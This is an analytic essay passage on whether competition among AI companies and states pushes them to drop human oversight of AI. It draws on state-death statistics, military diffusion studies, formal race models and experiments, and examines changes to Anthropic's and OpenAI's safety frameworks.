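The political scientist Allan Dafoe covered both companies and states in one argument in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most scholars who study particular inventions reject it because they find people making choices at every stage. Dafoe argued that both sides could be right at different scales. People in one place may choose their technology for many reasons over a few years. But over a longer period and a larger area, economic and military competition narrows the range of choices that last, because societies with less productive or less powerful technology lose ground. He called this account "military–economic adaptationism".

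The same-pressure reading comes directly from this argument. Dafoe gave military and economic competition the same role, and replacing his "technology" with "unsupervised AI" produces a position close to Hendrycks's. That substitution assumes that both kinds of competition favour the same thing. Steel and electricity helped both factories and armies, but customers and commanders may want quite different amounts of human supervision. The substitution also assumes that the argument holds at a small scale. Dafoe's argument is strongest over long periods and many societies, while predictions about AI races concern a few laboratories and governments over a few years, where he leaves the most room for choice.

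### How often companies and states disappear

Elimination can have a strong effect only if losers disappear fairly often. According to the US Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics, about 8% of American companies with employees close in a typical year, not counting those merely bought by another company. Most of the companies that close are small and young. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that about a fifth of new businesses close within a year and about half within five. Large companies close far less often.

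States disappear much more slowly than companies. Nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist, according to a reviewer quoted by the publisher of *State Death*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal's book on how such losses happened. Losing half of all states over about 190 years works out to less than 0.4% a year, roughly a twentieth of the rate for American companies. That figure includes states that merged voluntarily.

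Quantitative studies of the nineteenth century usually cover only about a tenth of the states that existed, according to Griffiths (2025). Hundreds of others, mostly in Africa and Asia, had largely disappeared by the start of the twentieth century as European colonialism spread. He thinks this may be the largest extinction of states in history. If, hypothetically, four out of every five states vanished within a century, the annual rate would still be only 1.6%, a fifth of the rate at which American companies close in ordinary times. But the lost states had faced much stronger armies, so competition can eliminate most states when the gap in power is wide enough.

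Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that violent state death, meaning conquest and occupation, virtually ceased after 1945. North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 is probably an exception. *What's the Difference?* (2022) quotes her observation that voluntary unifications, such as those of Germany and Yemen, and voluntary break-ups, such as that of Czechoslovakia, now far outnumber violent deaths. Even ten violent deaths since 1945, among an average of about 150 states, would be a rate below 0.1% a year.

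These rates strongly affect how quickly a practice could spread by elimination alone. If every organisation that disappeared had kept its human checks, and none of the others changed its practice, the number of companies with human checks would halve in about eight years at a rate of 8% a year. The number of states with such checks would take about seven centuries to halve at 0.1% a year.

Even the figure of seven centuries depends on the assumption that states die because they are careful, which Fazal's findings make doubtful. She found only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, because each rival feared that the other would seize the territory first. Russia, Prussia and Austria eliminated Poland as a state in this way in 1795. If location explains much of which states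 die, elimination does not select strongly for good armies, let alone automated ones, and the covariance between military practice and survival in the Price equation is small.

Scholars dispute why conquest became rare, and the answer bears on whether it will stay rare. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States has promoted, and warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025) tested the norm in the developing world and did not find the same effect on sovereign states. State death there became less likely after 1945 only for what the chapter calls territorial contenders, non-sovereign entities which the norm was not supposed to protect. This casts doubt on the norm as a general explanation, but rich and nuclear-armed states, the ones most likely to race over military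 AI, still have a low death rate.

Defeated states have almost always survived since 1945, so a government that keeps its officers in charge of retaliation is very unlikely to be conquered because of it. Commanders may still fear conquest, and that fear is enough to make them act in anticipation of it. The survival record does weaken the case for gambling in Hendrycks's hypothetical war. But leaders are less secure than their states, and a government that expects to fall after a defeat may gamble even if the country would recover.

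Companies vary more than the 8% figure suggests. Elimination probably matters a good deal among the advertising agencies, shops and software firms that use AI. The laboratories that build the most advanced models are few and large, and investors can fund them through years of losses, so Alchian's test of realised profit does not apply while the funding lasts. Their managers watch one another and act on forecasts, so competition among these laboratories resembles competition between states more than competition in the rest of the economy does.

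### How armed forces copy one another

If states rarely die, military competition has to spread practices mainly through imitation and fear, and there is good evidence that it can. *Technological Change and the International System* examined the past two hundred years and found that states adopt new technology faster when power is spread among several states than when it is concentrated in a few. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, and governments' policies to promote technology were related to their concerns about rising competition. On this account, countries adopt technology partly because they anticipate attack or coercion and want to avoid it, so competition can spread technology without any state being conquered.

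States can also lose ground for a long time before they react. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) reports that income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, but grew by only 7% in Russia. Russia also lost the Crimean War in 1856, yet it survived, and its government responded by abolishing serfdom in 1861 and introducing universal conscription in 1874. A company that far behind would probably not have had eighteen years to reorganise.

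Copying an army is harder than buying its equipment. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an organisation must change to use it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier in the First World War, yet only a few navies have ever used carriers well, because carriers are expensive and a navy has to reorganise itself around them. Nuclear weapons have spread to only nine states in eighty years. States that cannot or will not copy an innovation can find a way to counter it, ally with a state that has it, or stay out of the contest.

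E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* cites Farrell and Terriff's finding that major military change needs both new technology and organisational restructuring. It adds that civilian leaders and society's values constrain what armed forces can do.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which enabled many uses, rather than to a specific weapon. An army can obtain AI software cheaply once companies have built it, but using it well may require changes throughout the organisation. Dropping a human check costs almost nothing, so money would not slow it down. However, it takes authority away from officers who have a say in the decision. Horowitz's theory suggests that new or loosely organised forces, with fewer established routines to protect, might drop their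 checks sooner than the large old armies that writers on AI races usually have in mind.

Armies may also copy companies instead of each other, and what works in business may not work in war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) examines how the economic setting that produced ChatGPT affects whether military AI is viable. Battles are too rare to give an army the steady feedback that companies get, and an enemy tries to make each one different from the last.

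AI may take a long time to change warfare. *Engines of Power* (2023), by Dafoe and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, uses the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies have broad but delayed effects on armed forces, partly because those effects come through the productivity of the civilian economy. If so, a general who automates early out of fear of a rival may be defending against an advantage that the rival won't have for decades.

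Some military haste has little to do with foreign rivals. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* finds that American acquisitions suffer from excessive optimism, which it traces to cognitive biases, a "can-do" culture, competition between the services for resources, and programme managers who exaggerate to win funding. A treaty with China or Russia would not remove these causes. An army and an air force competing for the same budget could push each other towards automation even without a foreign enemy.

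### Companies inside rival states

Companies compete within states that compete with each other. A careless company can damage the reputation of its country's whole industry through an accident, or strengthen the country through a breakthrough. Governments therefore have reasons to care about what companies do that the companies don't share. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) defines an asset as strategic when companies or military organisations will not, on their own, handle its important effects on the rivalry between states well.

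The Price equation can describe nested competition by splitting selection into a part between countries and a part within them. If companies keep their practices, so that nothing changes in transmission, it reads:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W, Z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}_c(w, z)\right]}{\bar{w}}$$

Here z is 1 for a contract held by a careless company (one that has dropped its human checks) and 0 for one held by a careful company. Z is the share of a country's contracts held by careless companies, w is the growth of a contract's holder, and W is average growth in a country. The first term is positive if countries with a higher Z grow faster. The second term is the average, across countries, of the growth advantage that careless companies have over careful ones in the same country.

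In this invented example, two countries have 100 AI contracts each. Careless companies hold 20 in the cautious country and 80 in the hasty one, or half of the total. Without rivalry between the countries, contracts with careful companies multiply by 1.1 in each period and contracts with careless companies by 1.2. If rivalry protects careful companies, every growth factor in a country falls by half the country's careless share, that is, by 0.1 in the cautious country and 0.4 in the hasty one. If rivalry rewards careless companies, every factor rises by the same amounts. The table shows the change in the careless share after one period, in percentage points.

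| Effect of rivalry between countries | Between countries | Within countries | Total | New careless share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.8 | +1.4 | +2.2 | 52.2% |
| Protects careful companies | −4.0 | +1.8 | −2.2 | 47.8% |
| Rewards careless companies | +3.9 | +1.1 | +5.0 | 55.0% |

Counting contracts confirms the second row. The cautious country ends with 80 careful and 22 careless contracts, and the hasty country with 14 and 64, so careless companies hold 86 of 180. Their share rose within each country, from 20% to 21.6% and from 80% to 82.1%, but fell overall because the hasty country lost so much business. Someone who studied only one of the countries would conclude that competition was eroding oversight, which is the opposite of what the combined total shows.

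This protection doesn't last. In the same example, careless companies' share of the total falls to about 40% after six periods, then rises above its starting level by the fourteenth. By then the hasty country has almost no contracts left, so competition between countries can do little more to lower the careless share, while careless companies have kept gaining inside the cautious country. Rivalry between states can favour careful industries for a while, but a government that wants to keep its advantage has to stop careless companies from winning at home.

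Competition between countries can lead a government to supervise its companies more closely or to loosen its rules. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, China and the European Union grounded the model in March 2019 before the American regulator did. Foreign customers and regulators can punish a country's careless companies, which gives its government a reason to supervise them. A government does the opposite when it believes that its least cautious laboratory will build a powerful AI system first, and eases the rules or gives the whole industry money and computing power. Timing favours this second response, because the benefits of speed come early and accidents may come years later.

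Domestic rules address only part of the problem in that case. Suppose both governments removed the careless companies' advantage at home, so that all companies in a country grew at the same rate, but rivalry still rewarded the hasty country. The careless share would rise from 50% to 53.3% instead of 55%. The remaining rise comes from the difference between the countries, and ending it would require an agreement between the two governments or a change in what they believe about the value of haste.

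Real countries are less separate than the two in the example. AI companies sell abroad and copy foreign rivals, so a practice that starts in a hasty country can spread to a cautious one without any government choosing it. A safety rule could spread the same way if a country with a large enough market refused to buy systems that nobody had checked.

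## Models of a race in which safety costs speed

Precautions take time, so a race gives every competitor a reason to skip some of them. Hendrycks's argument depends on this tradeoff, but he never works out how much safety competitors would give up. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes. He pointed out that biologists and economists have plenty of formal models of competition, and asked why someone who put the probability of doom above 80% had not built one.

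Cowen wanted such a model to account for people copying and recommending the AIs that please them, and he doubted that many people want ruthless assistants. He also wanted it to include people's ability to use contracts that reward an AI for good work, as employers reward workers, and to stop investing in AIs that shirk. Hendrycks had cited the Price equation but had not used it to work out what people would choose.

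Three models, from 2013, 2019 and 2022, concern another part of the argument, the claim that competition weakens safety. All three were available when Cowen wrote. The competitors in them are companies or states, and AI is only a technology that may work or may cause a disaster. The models therefore cannot show whether AI systems would become selfish, but they show when competitors would take more risk than any of them wants.

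### How much safety two rivals give up

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

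The maximum capability, µ, represents how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 0.8, the most capable team possible leads the least capable by 0.8 points, while a team that abandons all its precautions gains a full point.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Enmity, e, is how much less a team values a rival's success than its own, so a rival's success is worth 1 − e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

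They then look for the Nash equilibrium of this race. Suppose that n teams compete and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level:

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en} \ \text{ if } \mu < en, \qquad s = 1 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

The formula gives the safety level at which a team's gain from cutting safety equals its loss. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and µ is 0.8, that level is 0.8. A team that cuts its safety to 0.79 raises its chance of winning by 1.25 percentage points. Winning is worth about 0.4 more to it than losing, since the winner's AI works 80% of the time and the team values a rival's success at half its own. The higher chance of winning therefore adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. But the team would have won half of the races anyway, and in those the cut adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster. This lowers its expected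 payoff by the same 0.005, so the cut isn't worth making.

If enmity is 1, the same cut in safety gains a team twice as much without increasing the expected loss. Both teams cut their safety level to 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%, compared with 20% at an enmity of 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, so neither gains from the extra danger. Each team's expected payoff, on its own scale, is 0.2, compared with 0.5 if both had taken every precaution. At an enmity of 0.4 or less, both teams choose complete safety.

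In the model, the same rules can produce a safe race or a very dangerous one, depending on how much the competitors mind losing. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the real value of µ.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI teams were close to complete ignorance, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. They also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ still at 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

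| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 20% | 60% | 68% | 84% |
| Only its own | 64% | 73% | 78% | 87% |
| Everyone's | 49% | 73% | 73% | 87% |

In every column, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.1. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity, because if it took more care, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 with an enmity of 1 has a safety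 level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

Additional teams make the race more dangerous in this table, but they can make it safer if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats several others. With a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

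Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology, merging teams and steering research towards methods where cutting corners gains little. They admit that keeping capabilities secret could get in the way of trust. But in their model, information about capability raises the danger, and inspectors who reported only on rivals' precautions would not be giving teams that information. The model can't be used to assess such inspections, because its teams cannot promise a safety level and then prove they kept to it.

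### When carelessness spreads by copying

Armstrong's teams calculate their best choice, whereas evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads when people copy whatever has done well, which is closer to Hendrycks's argument. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to model 100 development teams that race each other in pairs. In each round, a team can follow safety procedures, which costs money, or skip them and move 1.5 times as fast. A team that skips them risks a setback that destroys everything it has earned, and the risk grows with the share of rounds in which it skipped them. It may also be caught, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

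Some teams are always careful, some are always careless, and others start carefully and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. Teams tend to adopt the strategies of those that earn more, so ways of developing AI spread by imitation.

In a short race of 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000, the small earnings along the way hardly matter. Two careful teams share the prize and so earn 50 each per round. A careless team that meets a careful one wins the whole prize in 67 rounds, or 150 a round, unless it suffers a setback. The careful team earns almost nothing. The average earnings per round depend on the risk of a setback:

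| Risk of a setback for a careless team | Both careful | Careless against careful | Both careless | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | Carelessness, and the teams gain |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | Carelessness, and the teams lose |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | Care |

Han and colleagues put the boundaries at risks of 33% and 78%. They call the range between these the dilemma zone, where everyone would earn more if all teams were careful, but teams copy the careless ones. They recommend regulation only in this zone. Above 78%, teams become careful without regulation, and below 33%, Han and colleagues think regulation would slow down useful innovation.

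At a risk of 70%, in the upper part of the dilemma zone, a careless team earns 45 against a careful rival, less than the 50 it could earn by being careful, so no team would gain by defecting if all the others were careful. Carelessness spreads anyway because a careful team earns nothing against a careless one. An agreement to be careful could therefore hold without much enforcement once all the teams had joined it, whereas at 60% each team would still be tempted to leave.

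Their advice about low risks depends on whose losses they count. They measure social welfare by the teams' average earnings. When they had the competitors share the damage from a setback, the boundaries stayed the same in a short race. But people outside the race have no payoff in the model. If a 20% risk of a setback included a 20% risk to the public, it would be a mistake to call that region an "innovation zone".

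As more teams compete, the dilemma zone widens and the safe zone disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one team will be careless and win. In very long races, the final prize is so far away that steady earnings matter more, so care spreads more easily. In these races, Han and colleagues find a region where teams are too cautious and would earn more by taking risks.

Later work by Han and others tested penalties. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing every careless team reduces carelessness in the dilemma zone but suppresses useful risk-taking elsewhere. Punishing only teams that have broken a voluntary commitment to safety avoids most of that harm. The survey *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) places all the competing development teams, such as "AI companies, nations", in the same population.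 This assumption fits the view that companies and states face the same pressure, but if their prizes and risks differ, they may belong in different zones.

### When safer technology raises the total danger

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft marked as preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states that compete to use a new military or political technology. They illustrate the trade-off between speed and safety with an example from the Cold War. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, which made a quick response more likely but, as he knew, also raised the risk of an unintended nuclear war.

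In each period of the model, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Each state has some chance of learning more in every period, and one that fully masters the technology wins without any risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by e, which is again enmity and is always below 1.

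One would expect safer technology to make the race safer. But if the most powerful version becomes a little less dangerous, states that had been waiting may decide to use it. The draft's first example has an enmity of 0.3, one state a step ahead of the other, and a 5% risk from a weaker version that a state understands better. Working through the model with those settings gives these totals:

| Chance of disaster each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
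|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use a weaker version | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits; if they draw level, both use the most powerful one | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version they have | 17.1% |

Researchers who cut the risk of the powerful version from 25% to 16% would make a disaster more than four times as likely. Further progress would help, since the states would already be using the most powerful version and would use it more safely. But even at a risk of 6%, the total risk would be 6.4%, still higher than when the technology was so dangerous that both states preferred to wait.

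Stafford and colleagues find that lower enmity never increases the danger. Doubling enmity to 0.6 in this example makes both states use their most powerful versions of the technology even at a 25% risk, which raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from 3.7% to 26.7%. Cutting the risk to 16% would lower that chance to 17.1%. Safety research therefore reduces the danger more reliably between bitter enemies, who would use the dangerous technology anyway, than between moderate rivals, who might become less cautious as the technology gets safer.

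These results are close to a best case because, when the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues use the least dangerous one, which real governments might not find. They suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share safety findings until they are good enough to reduce the risk substantially. This advice is uncomfortable because scientists would have to judge how two governments will respond before they know whether their work is good enough. A state that keeps a finding secret may also use the technology sooner because of it.

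The draft's other main result is that a race can become safer or riskier when a lagging state catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology works fairly well, the laggard gambles on it, because waiting would probably mean defeat. Catching up makes it more careful, since it can then compete with a version it understands better. If enmity is low, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by gambling, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. Outsiders would therefore need to know how hostile and capable the rivals are to predict whether helping a laggard would make the race safer.

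### What people do in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played in pairs in a race based on Han's model. Each round, they chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was 1.5 times as fast. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Depending on the group, a player who was always unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback.

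The players took about as many risks when the maximum danger was 90% as when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured separately, also did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned these comparisons in advance and expected both factors to affect the players' choices. The 2019 model predicts that care should spread once the maximum danger passes a threshold between 60% and 90%, but the experiment's races were much shorter than the model's, so its results do not directly refute that prediction.

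The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival having just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, like the laggards in the draft by Stafford and colleagues. The evidence for this is weaker, because the effect of race position was statistically significant in just one of the two fullest analyses, and Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their planned comparisons had failed.

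An evolutionary model fitted to the results matched them best when players' tendency to copy success was 200 times weaker than in the study's standard version and they changed strategy at random more often. People playing for small stakes may respond less to rewards than managers or generals do. But if decision-makers in real races also copy a rival's last move without weighing the danger, making the technology riskier won't make them careful, and the first careless act could matter a great deal.

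### A 10% chance of extinction against a 99% chance of defeat

The same framework covers a choice Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which military leaders weigh a 10% chance of extinction against a 99% chance of defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues also imagine leaders who automate bioweapons research and accept a 10% chance of leaking a deadly pathogen, so the danger need not come from autonomous weapons.

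Let victory be worth 1, extinction 0, and defeat d. Assume, in automation's favor, that it removes the risk of defeat completely. Automating is worth 0.9, since it brings victory in nine cases out of ten. Refusing is worth 0.01 + 0.99d. The two are equal when d is about 0.90, so automating is the better choice unless defeat is worth more than that.

Armstrong and colleagues also put victory at 1 and disaster at 0, so defeat is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. A leader automates if his enmity is above about 0.10, that is, if he considers extinction less than ten times as bad as defeat. A leader who thinks only of himself and expects to be killed after a defeat has an enmity of 1.

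If two equally matched sides both automate, the joint risk of extinction is 19%, as in the earlier example of two armies. Neither side gains an edge, and the prospects of both are 19% worse, whatever value they put on defeat. The enmity above which leaders would automate rises from 0.10 against a cautious enemy to about 0.19 against one that has already automated, because automation then brings only an even chance of victory. Leaders whose enmity lies between these values would therefore automate against a cautious enemy but hold back against one that had already automated.

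### The same sum for a company

Suppose that a company worth $1 billion faces a 99% chance of bankruptcy if it keeps people in charge of its AI, and a 10% chance of losing control of the AI if it doesn't. A loss of control would destroy the company and do $100 billion of damage to everyone else. The company can't be made to pay more than it owns.

For the company, automating has an expected cost of $100 million (10% of $1 billion) and refusing has an expected cost of $990 million, so it automates. For society, automating has an expected cost of $10.1 billion, more than ten times the cost of the bankruptcy it is meant to prevent. If two such companies both automate, the chance that at least one loses control is again 19%, and neither has an advantage over the other.

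The company behaves like a team with an enmity of 1, even though it has no hostility toward its rivals. Bankruptcy is the worst outcome for the company, so a rival's victory and a catastrophe are equally bad for it. An army has a high enmity because it fears defeat so much, whereas a company can have one because other people suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

One condition covers both cases. Let q be the chance of disaster that comes with dropping human checks, and r the amount by which dropping them lowers the chance of losing the race. Let L be the loss that decision-makers would feel if they lost the race, and H the loss they would feel in a disaster. Dropping the checks pays if

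$$qH < rL, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{L}{H} > \frac{q}{r}$$

The ratio L/H is enmity on the scale that Armstrong and colleagues use. A larger prize raises L, because the loser misses out on more, and a disaster whose harm falls mainly on others lowers H. With Hendrycks's percentages, q/r is about 0.10. The losses below are invented, in billions of dollars for the companies and on an arbitrary scale for the governments:

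| Decision-maker | Loss from losing (L) | Loss felt in a disaster (H) | L/H | Drops human checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government in a limited war | 5 | 100 | 0.05 | No |
| Government that sees defeat as the end of the nation | 90 | 100 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Company liable only up to its own worth | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| The same company if it had to cover all the damage | 1 | 101 | 0.01 | No |

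The table supports the same-pressure reading in one respect, since a company and a desperate government can face the same incentive. Stafford and colleagues say in a footnote that competition between technology firms can work like competition between states. They give the example of Facebook, which they say knowingly promoted content that provoked anger to protect its market share.

The remedies differ, however. A government's enmity falls if it has less to fear from defeat, which depends on its enemies. A company's falls if a court or regulator makes it pay for more of the harm. In their chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues propose strict liability for the developers of general-purpose AI, which would encourage them to buy insurance. In the example, the fair price of insurance against all the damage would be $10.1 billion, ten times what the company is worth, so it could not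 afford to drop its checks. This works only for disasters that leave an insurer able to pay, which excludes human extinction.

Extinction would also kill the company's managers, and a manager who thought about that would hardly accept a 10% chance of dying along with everyone else to save a business. The third row of the table therefore describes managers who don't believe in the worst outcome, or who have stopped thinking about it because their job is to look after the company. Many of them may sincerely think the danger is small. If they put q at 0.1% instead of 10%, the threshold falls to about 0.001 and even a manager who counts the whole harm would drop the checks in the example, so disagreement about the danger can do as much damage as indifference to it.

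### What these models leave out

None of the race models meets Cowen's request. They include no customers who reject an unpleasant AI, no rewards for an AI that behaves well, and no change in the AI in response to what people select. The danger is a probability that competitors accept when they cut corners. This fits a sudden disaster better than the gradual dependence in Hendrycks and colleagues' corporate story, where people never take a single large gamble that they could compare with a 99% chance of losing.

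The models also treat the gains from racing as a fixed prize. This fits two armies, which both end up with more danger and no advantage if they automate together. When two companies automate together, competition pushes down their prices and their customers keep some of the savings. Those savings give the public more reason to welcome a commercial race than a military one, though they might not be worth a 19% chance of catastrophe.

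Competitors in these models can't bargain either, although real ones can. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which a lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping to it. Companies could make some similar deals by licensing technology to each other, though competition law may forbid them to agree not to build a product. The models leave out other differences between business and war, such as how fast events move and how much each side can hide.

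The most important missing number is r, the advantage a competitor actually gains by dropping its checks. Hendrycks and colleagues choose 99% for the chance of defeat without saying where such an estimate could come from, and the benefit of speed is an assumption in the models. If removing officers from a decision lowered an army's chance of defeat by 12 percentage points instead of 99, at the same 10% risk of disaster, the threshold for enmity would rise from 0.10 to 0.83. Only leaders who thought defeat was almost as bad as extinction would then drop the check. If the advantage were smaller than 10 points, even an enmity of 1 would not justify dropping it, and an army that removed its officers would be making a mistake by its own standards.

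## What competition has done to oversight in companies and armed forces

The race models assume that a competitor gains by dropping its checks, and they show when it would do so. Actual decisions by companies and armed forces offer a rough test of whether competition erodes oversight. If it does, we would expect them to be loosening checks because of their rivals.

The cases can be sorted by whether anyone loosened a check or only reserved the right to, whether the people who decided named a rival as a reason, and whether cost, convenience or ideology would explain the decision just as well. None of these tests is conclusive. A manager may blame competitors for a decision made mainly to save money, and a general who fears an enemy may have reasons not to say so. The best-known cases are also a biased sample, since journalists seldom report that a company has kept a safeguard in place.

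### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous and committed the company to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

Anthropic named its rivals as the main reason. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who thought unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But the policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was acting in anticipation,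 before any careless rival had overtaken it.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons when it announced the change. Its staff found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. The company also complained of a political climate hostile to regulation. It doubted that one company could meet the highest requirements alone, citing a report in which the RAND research institute judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

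A company without rivals would also have struggled with ambiguous tests and state hackers, but it could have waited until it had solved those problems. Technical difficulties were likely to make the promise hard to keep, and competition made Anthropic unwilling to wait. This is fairly good evidence for the premise, although Anthropic had never had to use this check.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who study AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, found that dropping the promise to pause was a smaller loss than it looked. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The old promise also had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund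 had always doubted that the company would pause. They also note that a promise to pause gives a company a reason not to admit that its model has reached the threshold, so dropping the promise may make Anthropic's reports more honest.

The starting point did change. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict future safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will tighten them if its rivals adopt stricter ones or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises, which would be a form of imitation.

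An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

- **It is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

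If a competitor merely has one better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try hard to match it but does not promise to wait. Anthropic has not committed to delay in a close race against a careless rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team's capability is public, close races are the most dangerous. Anthropic still listed the appendix in version 3.4, from July 2026.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

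Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own safeguards depend on its rivals' behavior. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards before release for dangerous abilities rated "High", and during development as well for those rated "Critical". If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area. It must first confirm this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's.

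Fortune (2025) reported that critics of OpenAI's new framework had singled out the clause. But they quoted a short version from the announcement, "we may adjust our requirements", and OpenAI stated the conditions in the next sentence.

The last condition limits how far the clause can lower standards. Suppose companies score their safeguards from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a rival at 50. OpenAI could go down to 55. If the rival had the same clause, it could not then use OpenAI's reduction to justify going below 50, because OpenAI would still be stricter. Such clauses let every company lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful one, but they cannot start a downward spiral by themselves. The weak point is the judgement about overall risk, because if five companies each make a reduction that adds little risk, the total increase may be large.

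Under OpenAI's framework, its internal safety advisers are also supposed to consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The public announcement and the other conditions apply to the clause on careless rivals rather than to these ordinary decisions, so safeguards could be relaxed less visibly this way.

In the same revision, OpenAI removed one check entirely. It stopped tracking persuasion, such as a model's ability to manipulate political opinion, as a category of severe risk. It explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions, and that its usage rules already banned political manipulation. It did not mention rivals, and a company without any could easily have made the same choice, if only to avoid the work of testing. The clause that does mention rivals loosened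 nothing when OpenAI adopted it.

### Companies that paused

In February 2026 Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. Six months later OpenAI slowed down without that help.

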